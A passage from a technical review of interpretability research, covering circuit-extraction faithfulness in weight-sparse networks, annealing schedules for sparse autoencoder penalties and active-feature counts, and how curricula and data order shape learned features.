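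A designer who compares schedules by extracting one circuit from each network could therefore mistake variation in the search for an effect of training. Running the search several times on each network would reveal this variation, and testing the circuits on inputs for which the plausible rules predict different outputs would show which circuits to discard.

#### How normalisation can make a weak circuit look strong

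Part of the problem may come from LayerNorm, a step in many transformers that divides the activations by their overall size. Suppose that 100 nodes each add 0.1 to the signal for the right word, for a total of 10, and that the overall size of the activations is 100, so the normalised signal is 0.1. Now suppose that a circuit keeps only 10 of those nodes. Its signal is 1, but if the overall size has also fallen to 10, the normalised signal is still 0.1, and the circuit appears to work as well as all 100 nodes.

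To prevent this, Drori recorded the divisor in the full network and used the same one in the circuit. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be only 0.01. In the real networks, fixing the divisor made the circuits much larger at the same loss, but it did not make them reliably faithful. In a network with 3,072 channels, the circuits did better on sentences where the genders matched, but in one with 1,024 channels they did worse. All 100 runs on each network and task shared the same search settings, which may have been unusually lucky or unlucky for one of the networks.

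The original method has another step that could amplify a weak signal. After finding a circuit, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift its final scores to make its probabilities more accurate, though they say they are unsure whether this is justified. A thorough test of faithfulness should hold both this rescaling and the LayerNorm divisor fixed.

#### How far the criticism reaches

The criticism applies to how circuits are extracted, and Drori says it has little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. A network could have simple, readable mechanisms even though the search sometimes reports a different mechanism from the one the network uses.

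The post also tests a slightly different search. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than holding them at their averages (mean ablation), but later wondered whether mean ablation would have been more faithful. It would have produced circuits of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. A reply under the post, apparently from the original team, expressed surprise and said that their own experiments had generally found smaller circuits with mean ablation. It also praised the evidence that nodes changed their behaviour, and asked what would happen in networks trained without LayerNorm.

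Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits were not fully faithful. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on some other input, whereas mean ablation replaces it with the average. In early trials, this test was much harder for their circuits to pass. They argued that mean ablation was still unlikely to make a network look more interpretable than it is, since putting the network in an unusual state should usually harm its performance. The nonsense task is evidence against that argument, because the search found an unusual state that improved performance. Repeating the result with mean ablation would make the evidence stronger.

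Another reply suggested why such states are easy to find. A search that can remove thousands of nodes at once can choose nodes whose effects cancel. The proposed remedy is to let an opponent remove whichever combination of unselected nodes harms the circuit most. A circuit that contains the real mechanism should keep working whatever happens to the irrelevant nodes. The opponent also needs limits, such as one choice per batch of examples, or it could exploit noise to break even a faithful circuit.

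Circuits are also hard to compare between networks. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained networks to choose the next step in simple logical proofs, at five levels of sparsity from dense to 90%, with three seeds at each level. When they compared a dense network with a 75% sparse one, the circuits seemed to share many attention heads. Much of this overlap arose because many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule for breaking ties tended to pick the same heads in both networks. Breaking ties at random made the overlap fall sharply. The overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance.

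To test whether two schedules produce the same circuit, an experimenter should break ties at random and measure how much two circuits from the same network overlap. That overlap is the most one could reasonably expect between circuits from networks trained on different schedules.

### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove a single weight from the full network and see where its predictions change, without searching for circuits. Because the rest of the network stays intact, their method cannot create a mechanism by removing a convenient combination of thousands of nodes.

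A language model reads the passages where the removal has the most effect, and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters, each as a short computer program. One description might pick out words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted". Two quantities measure how good a description is. Let C₀ be the loss of the full network and C₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. Let C_f be the loss when the weight is present only where the description applies, and C_n the loss when it is present only where the description does not apply. Then

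recovery = 1 − (C_f − C₀)/(C₁ − C₀),

inverse = 1 − (C_n − C₀)/(C₁ − C₀).

A good description of a weight has high recovery and a low inverse. Suppose that removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only where the description applies leaves an increase of 0.002, so recovery is 0.8. Restoring it only where the description does not apply leaves an increase of 0.009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse, in this case 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and its description applies to no more than half of all positions in the text. The limit on positions excludes the description "always", which would otherwise get a perfect score for every weight.

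The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. "Robust" means that the average score over ten new samples of text was reliably high enough.

| Network | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
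| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two networks trained on stories have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. About 98% of the sparse network's weights are zero, so the dense network has 50 times as many nonzero weights. If the sampled weights are typical, the dense network has more weights with a robust description than the sparse one, but also about 54 times as many without one. Most of the gain in interpretability comes from having far fewer weights to explain.

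Each surviving weight in a sparse network has a larger effect, but this does not fully explain the gap. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim grouped weights by how much removing them changed the loss, and the sparse networks did better within every group. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter had robust descriptions.

This is good evidence that sparse training makes a network easier to inspect, even if some extracted circuits are wrong. The evidence is limited because the descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it does in those cases, and the study sampled only weights in the layers between attention layers. Most nonzero weights in the sparse networks still had no robust description.

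The study compares networks with different final sparsity, so it does not show whether annealing helped. Its test would work well for comparing schedules because it requires no assumptions about which tasks or circuits matter.

### The cost of scaling up

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this requirement "terrible" and says the team accepts the downside of having to train interpretable models from scratch for the sake of clean circuits.

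Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Modern AI chips multiply large blocks of numbers at once and cannot easily skip zeros scattered through a block. According to Gao and colleagues, the units that multiply blocks on the H100, a widely used chip, perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the units that could handle scattered weights perform about 60 trillion. Some chips can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, with two in every group of four, but this at most doubles the speed and would restrict which connections the network could keep.

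Even with better handling of zeros, training would take a lot of computation, because the method has to calculate an update for every deleted weight in case it returns. Annealing adds to this computation. Even if hardware could skip every zero, the straight-line schedule would use an average of 25% of the weights, whereas a network with one nonzero weight in 1,000 from the start would need very little computation per step. Extending the decline to 80% of training would raise the average to 40%. Gao and colleagues expect the extra computation to become massive at larger scales, so it matters whether the fast schedules that matched the slow ones on loss also produce circuits of the same quality.

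Larger networks are harder to interpret as well as more expensive. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year after their work first appeared, still lists this as a challenge. Complex tasks may also need circuits too large for a person to follow, even if every part has a clear meaning.

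Researchers could avoid training a sparse network of frontier size by using a smaller one to study an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues trained sparse networks alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. In a sparse network, they found a channel that tracked whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. Changing this channel and translating the change through a bridge made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

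## Annealing activation sparsity

The weight-sparse networks of Gao and colleagues can still have many active units on any one input. To get few active units per input, researchers can constrain the network itself, either from the first training step or, as with sparse attention, after ordinary training. This can change the network's features. Alternatively, they can train an SAE to describe a finished network's activations. The SAE's schedule can change which features appear in that description, but it can't change the network. Most work on annealing activation sparsity concerns SAEs, so a claim that a schedule gives "better features" is often a claim that the SAE describes the network's activations better.

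### Why SAEs phase in the penalty

An SAE rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by the strength fᵢ with which that feature fires. If x̂ is the result, a common training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The second term is an L1 penalty, which keeps most features inactive on any one input. If the penalty is too strong early in training, many features stop firing altogether, and these dead features take up space in the dictionary without representing anything.

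The February 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, offers an explanation. In very wide SAEs, most features fired extremely rarely. The team suggested that these features had never found a useful direction, so whenever one fired, it added more to the loss than it removed, and training pushed it to fire even less often.

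A rough calculation shows how strong this push can be. Suppose a feature acts alone and has a random direction. Firing slightly more strongly lowers the loss only if x's component along that direction exceeds λ/2. Anthropic scales activations so that this component is typically about 1 in size, and suggests a λ of 5, so the threshold is 2.5. If the component follows a bell curve, only about 0.6% of inputs exceed the threshold, and the gradient weakens the feature on all the others. With λ at zero, half of the inputs would strengthen the feature, giving it time to turn towards something useful. Once a ReLU feature is silent on every input, it gets no gradient from this loss and can't recover.

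The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes the standard remedy, L1 warm-up. The penalty strength λ starts at zero and rises linearly to its final value over the first 5% of training, or 10,000 steps in a typical run of 200,000. At the end of training, fewer than 1% of features were dead, meaning they had not fired in 10 million samples. The team therefore stopped using two older methods of reviving dead features.

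The improvement can't be credited to the warm-up alone, because the team also changed the penalty and the starting weights and did not test every change separately. The warm-up's effectiveness also varies with the size of the SAE. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites 64.7% dead features for a later Anthropic SAE with 34 million features.

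Some features die for reasons that have little to do with the sparsity schedule. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) discusses stale momentum, in which the optimiser keeps a running record of past gradients for a feature that has stopped firing. If the feature fires again, that record can cause an outsized update that permanently stops it from firing. Updating only the active features substantially reduced the number that died.

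### p-annealing

An L1 penalty also has a side effect called shrinkage. It pushes on strong activations as hard as on weak ones, so the SAE underestimates how strongly a feature is present. An L0 penalty would avoid this, but gradient descent can't minimise it. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, introduced a schedule that moves from L1 towards L0. At training step s, the penalty is

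λₛ Σ fᵢ^p, with p = pₛ.

The sparsity penalty sums the feature activations, each raised to the power p. At p = 1, this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches 0, every nonzero term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues held p at 1 early in training, then lowered it linearly to 0.2 by the end.

Lowering p below 1 makes the penalty non-convex. Suppose two features point in the same direction and their strengths must add up to 1. At p = 1, the penalty is the same however the total is divided. At p = 0.2, the penalty is 2 × 0.5^0.2 = 1.74 for an even split and 1 if one feature has all the strength. The penalty now has two minima with a ridge between them, as in the branching objective earlier. Whichever feature is slightly stronger when p starts to fall will probably end up with all the strength.

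The convex example from earlier shows why p shouldn't start low. With λ = 0.5, the objective becomes

½(x − 2)² + 0.5|x|^p.

At p = 1, x converges to 1.5 from any starting point. If p then falls to 0.2, x rises to about 1.94, which removes most of the shrinkage. But if p is 0.2 from the start, the penalty is so steep near zero that any x starting below about 0.024 falls to 0 and stays there. Both runs end with the same objective, but its final value is 0.57 in the first and 2 in the second.

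The method needs a second schedule for λ. An activation of 0.1 contributes 0.1 to the sum at p = 1 and 0.63 at p = 0.2, so a constant λ would make the penalty much stronger as p fell. Karvonen and colleagues correct for this after each change in p, using recent batches of activations:

new λ = old λ × Σ f^(old p) / Σ f^(new p).

The final λ depends on what the SAE did during training. Two runs that start with the same λ but use different schedules for p can end with different objectives, so a fair comparison requires checking their final objectives.

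Karvonen and colleagues tested p-annealing on language models trained to predict moves in chess and Othello, where the list of board properties to look for, such as "there is a knight on f3", comes from the rules. For each property, they found the SAE feature that detected it best, scored that feature from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores. SAEs with p-annealing consistently scored higher than SAEs with a constant L1 penalty. The p-annealed SAEs did about as well as gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation per pass, although in some cases the gated SAEs preserved more of the model's performance.

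This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that annealing helps, because the two sets of SAEs finished with different penalties, p = 0.2 and p = 1, and that difference might explain the whole gain. A fair control would be an SAE trained at p = 0.2 throughout. Karvonen and colleagues report only that, in their initial experiments, training at low p tended to get stuck in local optima.

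P-annealing does not prevent dead features, since it changes the exponent of the early penalty and not its strength. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that only about 73% of features stayed alive under p-annealing in SAEs with 4,096 features, trained on Pythia 160M. When p-annealing was combined with a constraint that ties the direction used to detect each feature to the direction used to write it, almost no features died, and the SAEs explained more of the variance at most sparsity levels. At the highest sparsity levels, p-annealing alone was slightly better at preserving the model's predictions.

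Better scores for sparsity and reconstruction don't guarantee interpretable features. Anthropic's February 2024 notes also describe a penalty that levels off for strong activations, as a low-p penalty nearly does. It improved both scores, often by a wide margin, but the features were much harder to interpret, and some fired on more than 10% of inputs. The board-game scores offer some reassurance about p-annealing because they measure what the features detect.

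### Annealing the number of active features

A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features on each input and sets the rest to zero. It has no sparsity penalty, so k is the natural thing to anneal.

The idea is older than language-model SAEs. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained networks on handwritten digits and found that when k was as low as 15, the network assigned individual units to whole groups of similar images in the first few passes through the data. Those units kept being selected, and the others got no gradient. Makhzani and Frey therefore started at k = 100, which gave every unit a reasonable chance of selection early on. They lowered k linearly to 15 over the first half of training and held it there for the second half.

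*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used a shorter version for 256 SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. k started at the number of dimensions in the model's activations, about 4,000, and reached its target after 10% of training. Some features had not fired until halfway through the run when k was fixed. Dead features were rarely an issue with annealing, and the SAEs needed no extra loss to revive them.

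Annealing k may not be enough if the activations share a large constant offset, because the features that point along the offset are selected on every input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives the extreme case, in which the fraction of dead features approaches 1 − k/n, where n is the number of features. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, that is 99.2%. A larger k at the start lets more features train, but the offset remains when k is reduced. Subtracting the average activation beforehand would remove the offset.

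A schedule can also make feature selection gradually stricter. In *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026), a small network predicts how many features each input needs, and every feature gets a weight between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no decision. Moving these weights gradually towards 0 or 1 gave "modest but consistent improvements", but information could still pass through features with tiny nonzero weights. The last phase of training therefore switches to exact selection, so that the SAE trains under the same constraint that applies in use.

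### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent recipes differ in how long the warm-up lasts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) and *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raise the sparsity penalty over the entire run. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) phases in its penalties over the first 1,000 steps.

Most of these recipes combine the schedule with other measures. Anthropic's 2025 version adds a small loss that pushes silent features back towards firing, which the team calls "extremely helpful" against dead features. It also sets the starting biases so that each feature fires at a chosen rate. The team thinks this is important too, but again had not tested every choice separately. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to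 reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. At most 3 of its 16,384 features were dead at any recorded checkpoint.

Such losses have limits at high sparsity. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, found more dead features when only about 15 features were active per input, despite an auxiliary loss. Many features counted as dead still fired, but too rarely to pass the test. A dead-feature count therefore depends on how long the experimenter waits for a feature to fire, so comparing two schedules requires the same waiting period for both.

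Warming up the sparsity penalty over the whole run also makes comparisons harder, because the SAE barely trains at the final penalty. In Anthropic's 2025 recipe, the penalty is still at 80% of its final value when the learning rate starts falling to zero, 80% of the way through training. An SAE with a 5% warm-up trains at the final penalty for 95% of the run. A fair comparison would hold the final penalty for some time at a useful learning rate in both cases. It would also use several seeds for each schedule, because SAEs vary between seeds.

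### Constraining the network itself

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write simple stories while keeping its activations sparse. Extra gating weights score the neurons and attention units in each layer, and only the k highest-scoring ones stay on. The model processes each text both with and without the gates, in parallel, and training lowers the sum of the two prediction losses. After training, the researchers remove the gates, which leaves an ordinary transformer.

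The table shows the version in which each layer makes its own selection. The circuit identifies who receives something in a sentence. The third column gives the average number of active features in an SAE trained on the model.

| Model | Connections in the circuit | Active SAE features | Perplexity | L1 norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79 | 7.22 | 5.73 | 0.44 |
| k = 8 | 36 | 5.00 | 6.47 | 0.67 |
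| k = 4 | 30 | 4.01 | 6.58 | 0.76 |
| k = 2 | 54 | 4.90 | 6.55 | 0.71 |
| k = 1 | 36 | 5.33 | 6.58 | 0.70 |

Every constrained model had a smaller circuit and needed fewer SAE features. In a related version with k = 2, automatically written descriptions of neurons predicted their activity better, scoring 0.46 on average compared with 0.41. The effect lasted after the gates were gone, so the constraint had changed the network and not just its description.

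Ferrao and colleagues were surprised that the models became less sparse overall, which they inferred from the higher L1 norm. That inference is weak because doubling every weight doubles the L1 norm without changing how many weights are zero, so the models may just have larger weights. The norm also doesn't show how many neurons are active. Still, the results suggest that a network can become more localised without having small weights, which is a reason not to use L1 as a measure of interpretability.

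The circuit sizes should also be read with some caution. The researchers used the same search threshold for every model instead of matching performance, and the constrained models predicted text worse. As k falls, the number of connections rises from 30 to 54 and then drops to 36, which looks like noise, and the table has only one result per setting.

Since k stayed fixed throughout, the experiment tests a constraint rather than a schedule. A follow-up could lower k gradually from all units to four and compare the result with training at k = 4 from the start. Another could remove the gates halfway through training to see whether the small circuits survive. In toy models, at least, a temporary bias did about as well as a permanent L1 penalty.

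*Sparse-by-Design Cross-Modality Prediction* (2026) tested annealing on a network's own representation, using gates that learn to switch parts of it off. Without annealing, results varied more between seeds and the worst runs were worse, probably because the gates closed before the rest of the network had settled. An L1 penalty applied early silences SAE features in a similar way. The paper reports accuracy and calibration, so it is unclear whether annealing changed which features survived.

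### Lowering the learning rate to expose the inactive parts

An L1 penalty can also effectively remove a unit while leaving its activation visibly above zero. Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026) found this in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, where a network classifies snapshots of atoms as coming from before or after a physical transition. Each of the network's five parallel branches processes a differently shaped group of neighbouring atoms and outputs a single number z. The training loss penalises the size of z, more heavily for larger groups, so that only the branches the task needs should remain active.

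On one data set, only one branch survived. It computed the average orientation of the atoms, and the network was correct on 99.1% of validation snapshots. On another data set, three branches survived, and each almost exactly matched a quantity physicists already use.

Cybiński and colleagues could reliably identify the surviving branches only because they lowered the learning rate. Once a branch is no longer useful, only the penalty acts on it, with a gradient of constant size λ. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which cancels λ and leaves a step about as large as the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, an output of 0.004 therefore alternates between 0.004 and −0.006, however strong the penalty is. When they kept the rate at 0.01, the unused branches hovered around that level and overlapped with the weakest useful one. When they lowered the rate, the unused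 branches shrank with it while the useful ones kept their size.

This reflects convergence more than path dependence. The penalty determines which branches the task can do without, and the falling learning rate makes clear which ones they are. A designer who counts active units after training at a constant learning rate may therefore include some that the penalty has already made redundant.

Cybiński and colleagues also compared four ways of lowering the rate with the same training budget: a cosine curve, exponential decay, a single rise and fall, and halving whenever progress stalled. All four clearly separated the active branches from the inactive ones. Using a schedule may therefore matter more than its shape. The range of warm-up lengths in SAE training and the earlier comparison of learning-rate schedules are both consistent with this.

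Pruning to 99% sparsity was an exception, where the shape of the curve made a large difference, probably because each deletion was permanent. Dead SAE features also stay dead unless something revives them. If a constraint is reversible, a designer should compare one reasonable schedule with none, over several seeds, before searching for the best curve.

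## Ordering the training data

A restriction on the training data is usually reversible, because an example the network doesn't see early on can still appear later. A curriculum is a releasing schedule for such a restriction, because it starts the network on easy examples and adds harder ones until the network is training on the full data set.

### Why a curriculum might lead to a different solution

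Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave a formal definition. Let P(z) be the share of example z in the final training data, and let W_λ(z), between 0 and 1, be its weight at stage λ. Here λ measures progress through the curriculum, from 0 to 1. At each stage, the network trains on

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) · P(z).

No weight may decrease, and the entropy of Q, a measure of its variety, must keep increasing. With eight equally common examples, a curriculum might use two, then four, then all eight, raising the entropy from 1 bit to 2 and then 3. At λ = 1, every weight is 1 and the objective is the ordinary one.

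Bengio and colleagues hypothesized that training on easy examples first is a continuation method, in which the easy examples give a smoother objective that shows the overall shape of the problem. Their definition of a curriculum doesn't guarantee this. A network's loss on easy examples needn't be convex, and some of their curricula had only two stages, so the objective changed abruptly rather than gradually.

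One of those two-stage curricula taught a network to classify small images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The network trained first on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full range of shapes. Bengio and colleagues trained 20 networks for each switching time, each for up to 256 epochs in total. Networks that switched after 128 epochs, the latest time tested, made the fewest errors, even though the researchers had tuned the settings for training without a curriculum.

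Those networks had also seen more examples in total. As a check, Bengio and colleagues trained a network on both sets mixed together, and it did about as well as one that switched after 16 epochs. The extra examples therefore explain part of the gain. Order probably explains much of the rest, although the mixed network kept training on the simple shapes to the end, so its final objective was slightly different. The researchers inferred that the curriculum had led to different minima, but they did not compare the hidden neurons.

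Easy examples can also help for reasons unrelated to the path training takes. In another test, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 50 noisy points. Using only points on the correct side of the best possible boundary lowered the error from 17.1% to 16.3%. That problem is convex, so the gain must have come from excluding misleading examples.

### The dispute over starting small

The idea goes back at least to Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). Elman trained networks that read sentences one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The sentences contained embedded clauses, so a verb could be far from its subject. The networks learned the task only if they began with severely limited memory. Elman pointed out that this also restricts the data, since a network with a short memory can learn only from short stretches of text. An earlier version, *Incremental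 Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small*, reported that presenting the data incrementally also made the grammar learnable.

Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not confirm that starting small was necessary. Their conference paper, *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, presented evidence that simple recurrent networks could learn artificial languages without simplified input at the start. They gave the full account in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999). Bengio and colleagues were sympathetic to Elman's idea but acknowledged that Rohde and Plaut had seriously questioned it.

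The dispute was about whether a network could learn the grammar at all. Even if it can learn the grammar by either route, the two routes might produce different internal representations.

### What ordering does to performance

On ordinary image benchmarks, order makes little difference. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested thousands of orderings. Some put easy examples first, some put hard examples first, and others gradually enlarged the training set with examples chosen at random. The random orderings did as well as the rest or better, so Wu and colleagues concluded that any benefit came from the growing training set. Easy-first order did help when training time was short or the labels were noisy, which fits the convex example above.

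They also found that networks learn examples in a highly consistent order even when nobody imposes one. An easy-first curriculum may therefore add little to what gradient descent already does.

Language models often see each example only once, so a curriculum for them may sort the data from easy to hard and never return to the easy part. Such a curriculum does not meet Bengio's definition, because the weights of the easy examples fall to zero and training ends on the hardest text instead of the full mixture. An easy-first model and a hard-first model may then differ only because they finished on different data. The difference would count as path dependence only if it remained after both models had trained on the same mixture for a while.

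Recent results are mixed but more favourable than those for images:

- *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took three curricula in which the model did best partway through training and then got worse. It shuffled the data used up to the best point and retrained. The new models beat one trained on randomly ordered data of every difficulty, so leaving out the hardest text helped, but the ordered models were better still. This is fairly direct evidence for order, although choosing the point where the ordered run peaked favours that run.
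- In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, reversing one of the curricula lost much of its accuracy gain. The paper suggests that a curriculum may help by keeping the late part of training stable.
- *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered examples by their estimated influence on the model instead of by a human idea of difficulty. This beat random order by up to 12.4 percentage points for one type of model and 4.6 for another. The mix of sources barely changed during training, so the gain did not come from moving from child-directed speech to complex text, as earlier curricula had done.

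A falling learning rate complicates comparisons between data orders. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero over a single pass, the first fifth of the data gets 36% of the total learning rate and the last fifth gets 4%. Sorting from easy to hard then gives the easiest fifth nine times as much influence on the weights as the hardest fifth, and sorting from hard to easy does the reverse. A curriculum could fail only because the most useful text arrived when the learning rate was too low for the model to learn much from it. Repeating the comparison at a constant learning rate would test this. Experimenters could also keep the rate constant until the curriculum ends, then lower it during a final phase in which every run trains on the same shuffled data.

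### A task where order provably helps

Order can matter a great deal when a pattern is easier to detect in easy examples than in hard ones. In a parity task, each input is a list of values that are either +1 or −1, the answer is the product of k of them, and the network has to learn which k. If +1 and −1 are equally likely, no single value is correlated with the answer, and neither is any group of values that leaves out one of the k. Gradient descent begins by strengthening inputs that correlate with the answer, so it gets almost no signal about which values matter.

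Now suppose that most values are +1, and let μ be their average. If we multiply the answer by one of the values and average over many inputs, the result is μ^(k−1) for a relevant value and μ^(k+1) for an irrelevant one. With k = 5 and 5% of values at −1, μ is 0.9 and the two averages are 0.66 and 0.53, which distinguishes the relevant values from the rest. Once a network has found them, it only has to learn how those five values combine, instead of searching the roughly 75 million possible sets of five among 100 values.

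Shuffling weakens this signal. If only one input in 100 is easy, the gap between relevant and irrelevant values falls from 0.12 to 0.0012, and gradient noise can hide it.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) proved in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* that the order of the training data can determine whether a network learns a task in a given number of steps. For some mixtures of sparse inputs (mostly +1) and dense ones, a two-layer network that sees the sparse inputs first can learn parities of large degree. No fully connected network can learn them from the shuffled mixture in the same number of steps, even if it is wider or deeper. The theorem is about speed, so a network that eventually solved the shuffled version might have the same features.

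### How order can change features

A short calculation shows how order affects the weights. Suppose one training step uses batch A and the next uses batch B, with learning rate η. The first step moves the weights, which changes the gradient that B produces. To second order in η, the difference between doing A first and doing B first is

η² (H_B ∇L_A − H_A ∇L_B),

where L is the loss on a batch and H is its Hessian. Take a single weight at 0, with L_A = ½(x − 1)² and L_B = 1.5(x + 1)². With η = 0.1, A then B gives −0.23, and B then A gives −0.17. Halving the learning rate cuts the difference from 0.06 to 0.015. Covering the same distance then takes twice as many steps, so the total effect of order is about half as large. Order should therefore matter most while the learning rate is high.

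LeDoux (2026) argues in *The Order Is The Message* that these small differences cancel when the data are reshuffled every epoch but can add up when the order is consistent. Over 10,000 steps, contributions of size 1 add up to about 100 if their directions are random and to 10,000 if they all have the same direction.

LeDoux tested this on arithmetic modulo 9,973, training networks on 0.3% of the possible inputs. Every network saw the same examples equally often. With two different fixed orders, networks reached 99.5% accuracy on new inputs after 487 and 659 epochs. With reshuffling, accuracy was 0.3% after 5,000 epochs. A fourth order, designed to work against the task, prevented learning.

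The order also affected which features formed. The successful solution represented numbers as waves, as in other networks that learn modular arithmetic. Its main frequency corresponded to the structure of the order, which no individual example contains. This is more direct evidence of an effect on features than a change in accuracy is, and chance is an unlikely explanation because the frequency was the same for every seed tested.

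It is less clear that order selected among equally good solutions, since the reshuffled network never solved the task. Comparing the two successful orders would be more informative. Training also used the fixed orders until the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether the features would survive later reshuffling. Reshuffling the data late in training and tracking the main frequency could test this.

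*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) measured a broader property, the participation ratio. If v is the variance of a network's activations along each independent direction, the ratio is

(Σv)² / Σv²,

which is 2 when the activity is spread equally over two directions. Networks first learned either a rule based on one property of the input or XOR, a rule that depends on two properties jointly. They then learned a new rule with exceptions, with or without a simple-to-complex curriculum. Among networks that had started with the one-property rule, those with the curriculum ended with a participation ratio 0.062 higher. The comparison involved roughly 500 networks, so this small difference is unlikely to be chance.

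After XOR, the curriculum raised the ratio by only 0.019, which could easily be chance. This doesn't establish that a curriculum changes the representation only after simple pretraining, because the two effects differ by 0.043 and the published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.037 on that difference. The evidence on accuracy is firmer. The curriculum improved accuracy on the exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after the simple rule and 1.8 after XOR, and a direct test confirmed that these gains differed.

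Neither experiment compared circuits or SAE features. An experimenter could do so by training several language models on each data order, finishing them all on the same shuffled mixture, and matching features by their activity on the same text. As with Mutlu's digit classifiers, the experiment would also need pairs of models that share an order and differ only by seed.

### From degraded images to sharp ones

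A curriculum can also change the quality of the examples. Newborn babies see blurred images with little colour and low contrast, and their vision improves over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, turned measurements of this development into a training schedule. It has three parts:

- **Acuity:** images start blurred and become sharp.
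- **Colour:** each image is a blend of its grey and full-colour versions, and the share of colour grows.
- **Contrast:** the procedure splits an image into coarse and fine patterns and deletes those weaker than a threshold, which falls with simulated age.

The researchers wanted networks to recognise objects by shape, as people do, instead of by texture. They tested this on images whose shape and texture conflict, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Adults score about 0.96.

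An ordinary network trained on 1.5 million sharp images scored 0.34. Networks trained on three versions of the schedule scored 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90. The version that scored 0.70 moved through development fastest and was slightly more accurate on ordinary images than the network trained without a schedule (65.0% vs. 63.0%). The version that scored 0.83 lost 4.3 points of accuracy. Achille and colleagues found that long early blurring can permanently damage a classifier. A designer who wants shape-based features may therefore have to accept some loss of accuracy.

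Contrast mattered far more than blur. The network trained with only the contrast schedule scored 0.73, while the one trained with only the blur schedule scored 0.41, though each score comes from a single network. Lu and colleagues explain that strong coarse patterns carry an object's overall shape, while weak ones carry little more than texture. In another of their analyses, the ordinary network averaged about 0.43 over training, so blur alone may have had no effect.

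Lu and colleagues tested whether order mattered by applying the same levels of degradation in random order. They ran each version with three seeds, and the chronological schedule gave a consistently higher shape bias after the first 20 simulated months, or about 10 epochs. This is good evidence that the result depends on more than the variety of images.

However, the chronological networks finished on nearly perfect images, while the shuffled ones could still get degraded images in the last epochs. Ending on sharp, textured images would presumably weaken a preference for shape, so this difference probably doesn't explain the result. Training both groups on sharp images for another 50 epochs would show whether it does.

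Shape bias describes a network's answers and can be a poor guide to its features. Lu and colleagues showed this by plotting several networks' activations, taken just before the output, for pictures in which elements of a scene, such as clouds, form an abstract shape. In networks trained on the developmental schedule, pictures with the same hidden shape clustered together. The pictures clustered by scene instead in an ordinary network and in one trained on images with altered textures, even though the latter was among the more shape-biased networks. The developmental schedule therefore seems to have changed the internal representation, though these plots don't show whether individual neurons became easier to interpret.

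*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) extends the approach to networks that learn from videos without labels. It combines schedules for colour and sharpness with smoothly changing scenes and reports that each of the three makes networks more robust to corrupted images.

### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

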